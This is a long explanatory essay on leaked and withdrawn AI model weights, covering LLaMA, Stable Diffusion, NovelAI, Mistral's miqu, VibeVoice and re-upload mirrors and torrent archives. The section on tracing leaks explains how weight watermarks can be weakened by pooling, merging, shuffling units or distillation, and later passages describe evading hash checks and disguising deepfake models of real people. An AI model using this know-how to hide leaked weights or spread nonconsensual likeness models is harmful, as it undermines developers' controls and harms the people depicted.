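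Many users had no official LLaMA files to add the delta to. In *Prepare Vicuna Weights*, cleblainclb asked on Hugging Face for an alternative because Meta had not answered a request for LLaMA. *Getting Vicuna Weights* explains that the deltas exist because of LLaMA's licence, but then has readers download LLaMA from an unofficial upload on Hugging Face. *How to Prepare Vicuna Weight*, a copy of instructions by the makers of MiniGPT-4, a model that could discuss images, says that LLaMA's rules prevented them from distributing its weights, and that users should obtain these by following Hugging Face's guide "or from the Internet".

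MiniGPT-4's own file was only 45 MB, but it needed Vicuna, which in turn needed LLaMA (Willison, 2023, *MiniGPT-4*). Anyone who wanted to run MiniGPT-4 therefore had to get a copy of LLaMA. Deltas kept Meta's weights out of the projects' own downloads, but every popular project published this way gave people another reason to find LLaMA.

LMSYS dropped the method before Meta changed its terms. According to FastChat's version history, the group released Vicuna 1.3 as complete, merged weights on 22 June 2023, although the model was still based on the first LLaMA. Users no longer had to find Meta's files, because the download included them in altered form.

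### Openly licensed reproductions

Another way around the licence was to train a similar model from scratch. Meta had described LLaMA's design and training data in detail, so other people could imitate both. In April 2023 Together AI launched RedPajama, a project to rebuild the training data from public sources and share it. The first version of the dataset contained about 1.2 trillion tokens, compared with the 1.4 trillion Meta had used to train its larger models. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, researchers at Berkeley, then used this data to train OpenLLaMA, a series of models with LLaMA's architecture, and published the models under the Apache 2.0 licence.

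Software written for LLaMA could generally run OpenLLaMA as well, and companies could build products on OpenLLaMA without Meta's permission. This made it a substitute for the smaller leaked models. But the first OpenLLaMA series stopped at 13 billion parameters, so it had no substitute for the two larger LLaMA models.

OpenLLaMA also couldn't replace LLaMA as the base for a delta. Two models with the same architecture, trained separately, have unrelated weights in corresponding positions. If OpenLLaMA had −0.0120 where LLaMA had 0.0310, adding the Vicuna delta's 0.0015 would give −0.0105 instead of Vicuna's actual weight, 0.0325. With errors like this across billions of weights, the result would not be Vicuna. People who only wanted a capable language model could use a reproduction, but rebuilding a LLaMA-derived model from its delta still required LLaMA's own weights.

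### What Meta released in July

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and most commercial use (Meta, 2023). It was available through Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face, and included versions fine-tuned for conversation. In the announcement, Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model, but did not say how many it had approved.

Meta trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023, according to the page that carries its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*. The work was under way before anyone had posted the torrent, so Meta did not build Llama 2 in response to the leak. The leak may still have influenced the licence. Meta's *The Llama Ecosystem* (2023) describes how quickly researchers had improved the first model, and explains Llama 2 as a way to make the technology available more broadly. It doesn't mention the leak, but a company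 has little reason to credit a leak for a change of policy.

In Meta's own tests, the Llama 2 models performed better than the original LLaMA models of the same size. The tests included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

| Model | MMLU | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 35.1 | 6.95 | 14.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 45.3 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 46.9 | 10.9 | 18.9 |
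| Llama 2, 13 billion | 54.8 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LLaMA, 33 billion | 57.8 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 63.4 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 68.9 | 35.2 | 37.5 |

Llama 2, however, came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with nothing to replace the 33-billion LLaMA, which had been a good fit for a PC with 32 GB of memory. The 70-billion model takes up about 39 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, so the owner of such a PC would have had to move down to the 13-billion version. The 33-billion LLaMA beat that version on all of Meta's eight groups of tests except mathematics. For these users the leaked model was still better, and its main drawback was a strict licence.

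The conversational versions of Llama 2 gave Meta another reason to want people to switch. On a test of how often models produce toxic text, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA did so in 23% of cases and the conversational Llama 2 of the same size in almost none. But Meta also published Llama 2 without the extra conversational training, and anyone could train the safeguards out of the conversational versions, so the improvement applied only to people who used those versions unmodified.

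### Whether Llama 2 displaced the leaked model

The clearest evidence of displacement comes from people who built on LLaMA. On 1 August 2023, two weeks after Llama 2 came out, LMSYS released Vicuna 1.5, fine-tuned from the new model. LMSYS's *vicuna 7b v1.5* lists the Llama 2 licence in place of the old noncommercial one. The group moved LongChat, its model for long documents, to Llama 2 in the same month. These teams had to train each new version anyway, so changing the base model added little work, and it gave them better results and clearer legal terms. The change also affected many more people than the teams, because everyone who then chose the latest Vicuna was using Llama 2.

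Part of this shift was a change in legal status more than in behaviour. LMSYS had been publishing complete weights since June, although the original LLaMA licence gave it no right to do so. The Llama 2 licence allows redistribution if the recipient gets a copy of the terms, so LMSYS could now publish complete weights with permission. Ungated mirrors of Llama 2 could also be lawful, unlike those of the first model. Counting only unauthorised copies makes this look like displacement, even though people were still downloading the weights from someone other than Meta.

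Permission to redistribute also made Meta's remaining registration requirement less important. In July 2026, almost three years after the release, Meta's Hugging Face page still required users to share their contact details and accept the licence before downloading Llama 2. Users who objected could download a lawful mirror or a fine-tuned version such as Vicuna. As the economic model predicts, the requirement left some demand for copies from elsewhere, but permitted copies could meet much of it.

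Meta reported strong early demand for Llama 2, but its figures don't measure how many people switched from leaked copies. Al-Dahle (2023), in *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2*, reports more than 150,000 download requests in the first week, compared with 100,000 requests for access to the first model over nearly five months. The two figures count different things, and neither shows how many people already had a leaked copy. By late September, Meta counted over 30 million downloads of Llama-based models on Hugging Face, more than 10 million of them in the previous 30 days. Use was clearly growing fast after Llama 2 came out, but the total combines both generations and everything derived from them, so it would have grown in much the same way if everyone with a leaked copy had kept using it. The total of one billion downloads in Meta's *Celebrating 1 Billion Downloads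 of Llama* (2025) has the same problem.

Many of the new users were probably not switching from an unauthorised copy. Meta reports that customers of Google's and Amazon's cloud services had started more than 3,500 business projects with Llama 2. Like the company in the earlier worked example, most of these customers would otherwise have used a different model or none at all.

Copies of the first LLaMA are still in use. *llama-7b*, uploaded by huggyllama, offers the smallest model to people who have Meta's approval but have lost their files or had trouble converting them. The page has no check for this approval. In February 2025 it showed 193,615 downloads for the previous month, and in June 2026 it showed 189,033, a fall of about 2%, even though Meta had replaced the model several times. A smaller copy, *LLama 7B Hugging Face model*, had 11,946 monthly downloads in the spring of 2025. Its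 uploader, jeffwan, offers to delete it if it breaks any policy.

These numbers don't measure how many people use the model, since one automated program can download the same files repeatedly. They do show that much software still requests this copy by name. One likely reason is the number of adapters made for it, which the huggyllama page listed as 590 in February 2025. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that, like a delta, works only with the model it was trained on. Anyone who wants to run one of these adapters, or repeat an experiment from 2023, needs the first LLaMA, however good Llama 2 is. If Meta had openly released the first model's weights too, these users could have switched to an official copy by changing one line in their software.

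## Other leaks, compared by what the developer released afterwards

The official release came four and a half months after LLaMA leaked and contained different weights. Either the delay or the change in weights could explain why some people kept the leaked copy. Other leaks help separate these explanations because the delay ranged from one day to almost two years, and some developers released the same model that had leaked.

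| Model | How it got out | Gap before official release | What the developer released | What users did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Someone posted it on 4chan after researchers had received it | About 5 days | A slightly later version of the same model | Took up the official version quickly |
| SDXL 0.9, July 2023 | Copies reached torrent sites while testers had access | Probably days for 0.9, at least 17 days for 1.0 | The same model, then a successor | One major host kept its copy closed and waited |
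| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Someone posted it on 4chan, source unclear | 1 day | Apparently the same model | Passed round early test results |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Files appeared on Hugging Face early | 4 days | The same model | Worked out its design |
| NovelAI's V1 image model, October 2022 | An intruder stole it | About 22 months | The same model, with parts left out | Mixed it into other models |
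| Mistral's "miqu", January 2024 | A customer's employee uploaded it | No release | Nothing | Converted it for further training |

### Leaks just before a planned release

Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions, leaked between two official releases. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the weights to researchers and promised a public release soon. TokenizedHQ dates that announcement to 10 August 2022 and the public release to 22 August. In between, someone posted the model on 4chan, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the incident to 17 August, about five days before the public release.

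The leaked Stable Diffusion files probably differed slightly from the public release. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, researchers had version 1.3, while the company recommended that everyone else use version 1.4, which had a little more training. The public version's licence also allowed commercial use, so hardly anyone had a reason to prefer the leak.

That includes the people on 4chan. Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* (2022) quotes a TechCrunch report in which Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate" and pointed to the company's safety measures. One of these was a filter for offensive images in the official software, but users could switch it off. Someone who wanted to make fake pornography could do so just as well with the official version, so switching them from the leaked copy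 did not reduce the harm.

A leak this close to a release has little value. In the earlier worked example, a copy was worth 100 points to the programmer. If she gets that value evenly over a year, having the model five days early is worth 1.4 points, far less than the 30 points of effort it took to get an unofficial copy working. That effort would make sense only for someone who badly wants to be first.

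Stability AI had another leak a year later, this time of the image model SDXL 0.9. Its main part had 3.5 billion parameters, compared with about 890 million in Stable Diffusion 1.4. When Stability AI announced the model, it offered the weights to researchers and planned an open release of version 1.0 for mid-July 2023. Civitai (2023), a website where people share image models, kept a log of what followed. Copies reached torrent sites, as did malicious files disguised as the model. On 9 July anyone could download version 0.9 from Hugging Face, although Civitai had seen no announcement. Two days later the download required an application again, but Stability AI was accepting everyone who applied.

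From 9 July every application for access was approved, so the leaked copy saved people little more than filling in a form. The leak may have prompted Stability AI to loosen access, though it had planned an open release all along. The leaked and official copies of 0.9 were both licensed for non-commercial research only. Civitai expected more permissive terms for version 1.0, which came out on 26 July. It had already uploaded a copy of the model but kept it closed until Stability AI authorised access. Because Civitai depends on developers' goodwill, it had good reason to wait a few weeks, even if some of its users did not.

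Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, had the shortest gap between leak and official release. When Meta released it on 23 July 2024, VentureBeat mentioned "an alleged leak yesterday", and other coverage placed the leak on 4chan. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* reports that people were soon sharing test results that put the model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o on some tasks, and that the leaked repository had disappeared.

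The test results probably reached far more people than the weights did. The model takes up 810 GB at two bytes per parameter. Downloading it at the 11 MB per second that Presser measured for the LLaMA torrent would take more than 20 hours, so many people who started on the day of the leak would have finished after the official release. Even at 4.5 bits per weight, the model would need about 228 GB of memory to run. Meta asks users for their contact details on the official download page, *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024), which gives a few people a reason to look elsewhere. But the licence allows redistribution, so they could use a permitted mirror.

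The leak involving OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b may have consisted only of information about the model. A Hacker News user, skadamat, shared a link to a post on X under the title *OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face*. The number in the post's address encodes when it was sent, which was the morning of 1 August 2025 (UTC), four days before the official release. Commenters disagreed about whether OpenAI had revealed the model by mistake or "accidentally on purpose".

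OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) uses the episode as a demonstration. Someone told the model that details about it had leaked and asked how many "experts" it had in each layer. Experts are separate blocks of weights, only a few of which work on any given word. The model searched the web until it found an article with the answer, which was 128, with four active at a time. Neither this account nor the Hacker News discussion describes anyone running leaked weights.

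OpenAI also left little for unofficial versions to improve on. It released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence and had already quantised both models, so the larger could run on a single 80 GB graphics card and the smaller on a device with 16 GB of memory. It had also arranged in advance for llama.cpp, Ollama and other programs to support them. Volunteers had provided the quantised versions and software support for the first LLaMA.

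### NovelAI: the same model, 22 months later

NovelAI is a subscription service from Anlatan that generates stories and pictures. Its first image model was Stable Diffusion 1.4 with further training on anime art, and Anlatan kept the weights private. In October 2022 an intruder stole them, along with source code, and copies spread online. The following month Anlatan complained to GitHub about repositories that helped people find the stolen material.

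The code revealed training details that a later release of the weights could not make secret again. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, an anonymous user's guide to a later model, draws on them repeatedly. NovelAI had trained the leaked model on pictures from Danbooru, an image board where users label each picture with detailed tags. It had captioned each picture with some of those tags in random order and left out comics and the names of artists. Anyone training a rival anime model could copy these choices or try to improve on them.

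Other people also mixed the stolen weights into their own models, usually by merging, which means averaging two models weight by weight. If a weight is 0.20 in Stable Diffusion, 0.26 in NovelAI's model and 0.18 in another anime model, an equal merge of the two anime models sets it to 0.22. Averaging works here because both models started from Stable Diffusion, so their weights still correspond, unlike those of LLaMA and OpenLLaMA. A merged model can be merged again, and NovelAI's share shrinks each time without disappearing.

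Many users believe that most of the anime models from this period descend from the leak, but firm evidence for particular models is harder to find. An account named crackedNovelailLEAKmodel alleged in Japanese, on the Hugging Face page for Anything v4.0, that the stolen model had been used to make both Anything v4.0 and AbyssOrangeMix2. This anonymous accusation proves little by itself, but NovelAI's own release later made such claims easier to check, because anyone could compare a suspect model with a lawfully obtained original.

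NovelAI released *nai-anime-v1-full* on 20 August 2024, according to the model's file history. NovelAI called it the company's oldest anime model and offered it for research and personal use. The model is under both Stable Diffusion's own licence and a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use and requires people who share altered versions to keep the same terms. The release would therefore have given no commercial rights to a company selling pictures made with a merged model. NovelAI also published its second model, V2, which had never leaked, according to the guide.

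Although this was a same-model release, the official version of V1 was less convenient than the stolen one. To keep the download small, NovelAI included only the part that forms the image and the part that turns the result into pixels, so users have to copy everything else from Stable Diffusion 1.4. SurpassHR's *ModelBackup* offered the leaked model as a single 4.27 GB file. The omissions also change the official file's hash, so users can't compare hashes to confirm that the two copies contain the same weights.

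There is little sign that people switched to the official release. Its page had 48 likes in November 2024 and 58 the following April, by which time it had received one comment or proposed change. SurpassHR's copy was still available in September 2025, and so was deepghs' *animefull-latest*, a version of the leaked model converted for Hugging Face's image software. The deepghs page listed two small web apps that used the model, and the official page listed three. These figures suggest that the release displaced few copies, if any, but that is only a guess, because the numbers are small and likes and apps are poor measures of use.

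By then, most people who wanted better anime pictures had other options. NovelAI had released V3, based on SDXL, in November 2023, but only as a paid service. According to the guide, V3 produced much better pictures than the leaked model and recognised many more tags. The writer recommended the $25 subscription to anyone planning to make more than a few pictures. For such people, NovelAI's hosted service was probably a stronger competitor to the leaked model than the weights it published later.

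The service didn't suit people who relied on their own LoRAs, a kind of adapter that can teach a model a new character or style. The guide's writer thought NovelAI very unlikely to support these, because lawyers had advised the company that LoRAs were a legal risk. People who used them had to keep running models themselves, though by August 2024 they could choose ones based on SDXL, which had been openly available for a year.

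If NovelAI had published its model in late 2022, it might have won over people who were just starting to build on the leaked weights, but it would have been giving away the product it sold. By 2024 it had better models to sell, so it lost little by publishing the old one. Because the old model had been surpassed, the official release also had less use of the leaked copy to displace.

### Mistral's miqu: a leak with no release

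Around 28 January 2024, a Hugging Face user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model with 70 billion parameters, and someone posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat describes the clues that people used to trace it to the French company Mistral. The uploader's page gave the prompt format that Mistral used to separate a user's message from the model's reply. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". The model's quality also suggested an experienced developer. According to The Decoder, early tests mostly rated it as good as or better than Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, and sometimes better than the company's stronger Mistral Medium.

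Some users suspected Mistral of leaking the model on purpose, since it often released models with little announcement. But on 31 January its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model (post reproduced by TechBriefly, 2024). He said Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers, and had finished the main training by the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B. He added that the company had made good progress since.

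Mensch suggested on the uploader's page that they *Might consider attribution*, but did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. When someone else reported the page, a reply in *Ethical issue(s)* said that Mistral "seems to not care" and urged Hugging Face to ask the company before taking anything down. Mensch may have stayed calm for practical reasons. A takedown couldn't have recovered the copies, and calling the model old and hinting at a better one gave people a reason to look forward to Mistral's next release.

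Users replying to Mensch's comment argued about whether Mistral should now publish the whole model. One saw no sense in holding it back, because people had already converted the leaked weights to 16 bits several times. Another replied angrily that the model was stolen and might have serious hidden faults because Mistral had never prepared it for the public. He added that a company has to earn money, and that a game studio wouldn't publish its source code just because someone had reconstructed it.

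The conversion to 16 bits is a weak reason for publishing, because it does not restore what quantisation removed. If the original weight was 0.0310 and the quantised file stored it as 0.0300, the converted file also contains 0.0300, just in a longer format. People can train the model further in that format, as another user pointed out. But Mistral still had a more accurate version than anyone else, so an official release would have offered better quality than the leaked copy, an advantage that NovelAI's release lacked.

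Miqu soon had competition even without an official release. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in April 2024, so within three months of the leak people could lawfully download a newer model of the same size. Miqu probably lost many of its users that year. If Mistral had also released a model in April, it would have been easy to credit that release for the decline.

### How developers trace a leaked copy

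Mensch did not explain how Mistral knew that a customer's employee was responsible. A developer can try to trace a leak by keeping records of who downloaded its files or by making each recipient's files slightly different. Meta's personal download links for LLaMA gave it such records, but they helped only because the leaker had left a link in the torrent. If all the approved researchers received the same weights, Meta could not have told from the weights which of them had shared the files. A link can also implicate the wrong person if someone forwarded or stole it.

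Marking the weights lets a developer trace a leak without relying on such a mistake. Suppose a developer picks a million weights and, in each customer's copy, moves each one up or down by a tiny amount, *d*. It chooses the directions at random, keeps a secret list of them for each customer, and also keeps the original weights. When a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones. For each customer's list, it counts a difference as positive if it matches the listed direction and negative if it does not, then averages all million. For the customer whose copy leaked, the average is about *d*. For any other customer, the matches and mismatches cancel out and the average is close to zero.

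A user on the miqu page asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral had given partners the quantised version itself. Quantisation does not necessarily erase such a mark. If rounding adds errors that are typically ten times as large as *d*, they mostly cancel out too, because they are unrelated to the secret list. Averaging a million of them makes the typical error 1,000 times smaller (the square root of a million), or *d*/100, so the mark is 100 times as large as the remaining error. To hide it with random noise alone, the leaker would need noise about 100 times as large as the rounding errors, which would ruin the model.

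Customers can weaken their marks more by pooling their copies. If two of them average their weights, each customer's mark shrinks to half its size, which is still easy to detect in this example. If 100 did so, each mark would be no larger than the typical error. Merging with an unmarked model weakens a mark in a similar way. A leaker could also shuffle the order of the model's internal units, which can move the marked weights without changing the model's output, although a developer with the original might be able to undo the shuffle. Training a new model on the leaked model's answers, without copying any weights, removes this kind of mark altogether.

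Even a perfect mark identifies only the copy that leaked, so the developer still has to investigate who leaked it if a customer has 50 employees with access to the file, or if an intruder has stolen it from the customer's server. If every customer receives the same mark, it can prove only which developer's model leaked. Mensch's post did not make clear whether Mistral had given each customer a different mark.

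Tracing is most useful before a leak, as a deterrent. Like careful vetting, the threat of discovery might reduce the risk, but it won't deter a recipient who is careless or gets hacked.

### Models on devices, and closed models in 2026

Some developers put weights on customers' devices without offering them for download. Google, for example, designed Gemini Nano to run on phones. An app can encrypt the stored weights, but the device has to decrypt them to run the model, so a skilled owner may be able to copy them from the device's memory. Marking each customer's copy is also less practical when a company wants to send the same file to millions of devices.

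Developers of leading closed models usually keep the weights on servers they control or rent. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed theft of weights. This is hard to reconcile with the NovelAI case, unless they meant only major general-purpose models. NovelAI's model was a small company's adaptation of a public one. Miqu came closer to the leading models of its day, but Mistral had already given it to customers.

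The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers two incidents from 2026 that sounded like model leaks but did not give outsiders the weights of Anthropic's Claude model. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, which a company can attempt by training its own model on Claude's answers. Separately, a packaging error exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. There were also intrusions involving Claude Mythos Preview and Fireworks AI that year, but no one reported that a leading closed model's weights had become public afterwards.

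## Models withdrawn by their developers and uploaded again by others

If an official release draws people away from unofficial copies, withdrawing it should send them back, as NBC's departure from iTunes sent viewers to pirated episodes. Several developers have unintentionally tested this by deleting a model they had published. Other people soon uploaded the files again, usually to the same hub and under a licence that seemed to permit it.

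These copies faced fewer obstacles than bootlegs do. In the earlier worked example, a newcomer got 90 points from the official release and 50 from an unofficial copy. A licensed mirror on the same website is easy to find and carries little legal risk, so a newcomer might get 85 points from it and hardly notice the withdrawal.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5: from alleged leak to official release

Stability AI, the New York company Runway and researchers in Munich all worked on Stable Diffusion. In October 2022, Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face by itself. Stability AI called the release a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to remove it. In *Legal issue(s)*, julien-c announced the request on behalf of Hugging Face's staff and marked the page as disputed. He added that Hugging Face didn't know what agreements the two companies had, and invited both to explain themselves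 in public.

Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach. He wrote that Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich had developed the model, and that its licence was CreativeML Open RAIL-M, which allows redistribution but forbids certain uses. He thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation" used for the retraining. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the case.

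Neither company explained the reversal in the thread. One commenter guessed that Stability AI had misunderstood the licence and feared bad press. Another still called the release a "pirated copy". The same file went from alleged leak to accepted release because one of two co-developers dropped an objection, so whether a copy is unauthorised can be unclear when people disagree about who can authorise it.

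### Stable Diffusion 1.5: deletion and mirrors

The model stayed up for 22 months. During that time, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's index of web images, which was used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to sexual images of children. LAION withdrew the index immediately and published a cleaned version eight months later, with more than 2,000 links deleted. Because this did not change models already trained on the index, David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce such images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

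Stanford had identified the old, lightly filtered Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway deleted it in late August 2024, the day before LAION announced the cleaned index. Runway called the deletion a "planned deprecation" of models and code that nobody was actively maintaining. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still available. The timing suggests that concern about abuse played a part, though Runway didn't mention it in its statement.

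A mirror of Stable Diffusion v1.5 was in place about a week after the withdrawal. The mirror's Hugging Face page, *SD v1.5 community*, belongs to an organisation with one member. It hosts the main model, last updated on 7 September 2024, and a companion model that fills in missing parts of a picture, last updated a day earlier. On 4 November 2025 the page showed 2.36 million downloads for the main model and 476,000 for the companion. Hugging Face's counts normally cover the previous month. The organisation describes its models as "legacy" and "deprecated", but the main one had about 12 times as many monthly downloads as the popular copy of the first LLaMA.

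As with LLaMA, automated programs probably account for many of these downloads. The count still shows that much demand remained after the official page was deleted, and that one volunteer could meet it.

An official release may not win over users of a bootleg as easily as a re-upload wins over users of a deleted model, because nothing forces the bootleg's users to switch. When Meta released Llama 2, people with a working copy of LLaMA could keep using it. When Runway deleted its page, however, software that fetched the model from there needed a new address or a copy saved earlier. Impostors also have a reason to take over the old address, since much software still refers to it.

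Comfy-Org, the organisation behind the image-making program ComfyUI, also hosts a copy. Its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* includes a file with the same hash as Runway's original and a smaller 16-bit version. Comfy-Org says it keeps the model for technical reasons such as testing old software, and notes that it is several generations out of date. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of this copy, so any download total for the mirrors will be too low.

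### WizardLM 2: withdrawn within hours

Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, citing The Information, reports that they had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing that Microsoft required before release. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment.

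A few hours was more than enough time to download the smaller version of WizardLM 2. Its 7 billion parameters take up about 14 GB at two bytes each, so the download would take about six minutes at 40 MB per second, the speed of Presser's LLaMA mirror. The files carried the Apache 2.0 licence, so the people who shared them had good reason to think they were allowed to.

WizardLM 2 had missed a test rather than failed one, so Microsoft could have run the test and released the model again with the results. The official copy would then have had an advantage over the mirrors, and we could have seen how much users cared about it. Microsoft doesn't appear to have done this. People who wanted the model were left with copies that hadn't been through the test, which is probably worse for safety than a late official release would have been.

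### VibeVoice: withdrawn because of misuse

VibeVoice turns a script into speech for up to four speakers and can imitate a person's voice from a recording. Microsoft published the first version, 1.5B, on 25 August 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. A larger version, known as both Large and 7B, followed a day later. By 4 September Microsoft had removed the models and the code, according to vibevoice-community (2025), a group of volunteers who made a backup that day.

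The project's official page came back on 5 September without the code. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) explains that the company had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but gives no examples. In a copy of Microsoft's documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, a notice reading "Disabled due to widespread misuse" has replaced the installation instructions.

Microsoft seems to have become less hopeful about preventing out-of-scope use. In an earlier version of the notice, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the project until it was confident that "out-of-scope use is no longer possible". In the later version, it said only that it had removed the code. The original condition was probably impossible to meet, because other people already had copies of the files that Microsoft could not change.

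Microsoft removed the large VibeVoice model but continued to offer the 1.5B weights without the code for running them. Meta had done the opposite with LLaMA, releasing the code publicly but not the weights. The volunteers' version of VibeVoice supplies the missing code, along with unofficial tools for fine-tuning.

Mirrors of the large model rely on the MIT licence. *vibevoice-models* took its files from another user's copy and argues that the licence still applies to weights already released. *VibeVoice 7B*, which got its copy from the model hub ModelScope, invites any rights holder who disagrees to send Hugging Face a DMCA complaint. The uploaders acted openly, but whether a developer can revoke such a licence is a legal question.

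Microsoft released two more VibeVoice models over the following months. The download counts come from Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face as of 28 July 2026.

| Model | What it does | Official status | Downloads shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Up to 45 minutes of speech, four speakers, imitates voices | Removed | None |
| 1.5B | Up to 90 minutes, four speakers, imitates voices | Weights available, code removed | 35,100 |
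| Realtime, December 2025 | About 10 minutes, one speaker, prepared voices only | Available | 649,000 |
| ASR, January 2026 | Turns speech into text | Available | 701,000 |

Realtime uses voice files that Microsoft prepared in advance, and the company left out the part of the model needed to imitate a new voice. Leaving it out is a stronger safeguard than Stable Diffusion's optional filter. People who want a different voice in Realtime have to contact Microsoft, but they can use a mirror of the large model instead.

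Realtime had over 18 times as many downloads as 1.5B, but that doesn't mean it drew people back from the mirrors. It suits people building voice assistants, which need to produce speech quickly, but is no use to someone who wants to imitate a colleague or produce an hour-long podcast with four speakers. During the dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5, one commenter predicted that fewer people would upgrade to a more restricted version, and the same reasoning applies here. The volunteers added support for Realtime the day after its release and kept the older models, so their users could have both.

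### Stable Diffusion 2, and backups made in advance

Stability AI's own pages for Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 also disappeared from Hugging Face. Visitors saw a "not found" error, which looks the same whether the owner has deleted a model or made it private. One person was midway through a project that depended on one of the models. Other users pointed to unofficial mirrors, and one shared a script for downloading four of them, about 101 GB in total, in case they disappeared too.

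Some people copy models while they are still available. The user mrfakename, who has also maintained a copy of VibeVoice 7B, belongs to an organisation that had backed up 15 models by about September 2025. Hugging Face's *backups* page includes a request not to delete the collection, because the site's storage system shouldn't need extra space for it. This implies that the hub stores identical data only once.

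Hardly anyone was using these backups, with between 5 and 39 downloads shown for each model that had a figure. The copy of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a well-known language model that its developer still offered, had 5. Stable Diffusion 1.5's mirror had 2.36 million. The models differ in too many ways for the ratio to mean much, but obscurity can't explain the DeepSeek backup's low count. People seem to ignore a mirror while the official page works and turn to it when that page is removed. The comparison is better evidence of displacement than the Stable Diffusion mirror's total alone, because it includes a copy of a model that was still officially available.

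### The Civitai archive

In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. In this case the host, not their makers, withdrew the models, and the makers may have been happy for others to copy them. The people whose faces the models reproduced had the strongest objection.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed AI models of real people, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save what they could. The Discord channel had hundreds of members, and some shared a program that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face that July. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich had found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models, so the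 users had saved roughly a tenth of them on Hugging Face, not counting copies that 404 Media missed.

The uploaders gave the models names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users instead went to a separate website and entered a model's old name, former Civitai address or hash. The site showed sample pictures and linked to the disguised copies.

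Hugging Face's moderators could also compare the site's files with the researchers' list of hashes to find every exact copy of a listed model, even if it had been renamed. An uploader could evade this check by changing a trivial part of the file, but that would also break the archive's method of looking models up by hash.

Most of the models depicted women, usually celebrities or lesser-known internet personalities, and 404 Media's earlier reporting had shown people using such models to make sexual images without consent. Hugging Face's rules banned sexual content created without consent but did not explicitly forbid models of real people. The company did not answer 404 Media's questions. After Transformer sent Hugging Face links to particular models for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed some but not all of them.

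Civitai's ban probably still reduced casual use, as Bengio and colleagues would expect, because someone browsing Civitai would now need to know that the archive existed and how to search it.

### Torrents after the Nvidia deal

All these mirrors depend on a hub that agrees to host them. When Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion in September 2026, Huang promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer. Some users in a Hugging Face discussion didn't believe it. One was already looking for alternatives, "peer to peer if needed". Another predicted download limits and corporate restrictions, and was building a registry of models that people could share by torrent.

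The deal gave such projects a new argument, but the idea predates it. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* lists LlamaTor, a project started in September 2023 to share models by BitTorrent. Pirate Face, a newer archive, covers Hugging Face models under the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences and counts more than 669,000 as eligible (*Turn AI into torrents that live forever*). *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (Alvy, 2026) describes a members-only archive called LibreAGI and mentions two similar projects, LLM Torrents and DrForbin.

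Even popular models had few people sharing them. In September 2026, Pirate Face listed one to nine people sharing each available torrent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 765 GB, had one. If each person has a 50% chance of stopping within a year and nobody replaces them, a model with one sharer has a 50% chance of still being available after a year, while a model with seven has a chance above 99%. Another listing site, llama.garden, has a button for reporting torrents that nobody is sharing.

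LibreAGI tries to solve this by giving members credits for the data they share, at four times the basic rate when only one copy is left. It also publishes a catalogue with the technical details of each torrent, so that another site could reconnect the people sharing a file if LibreAGI closed.

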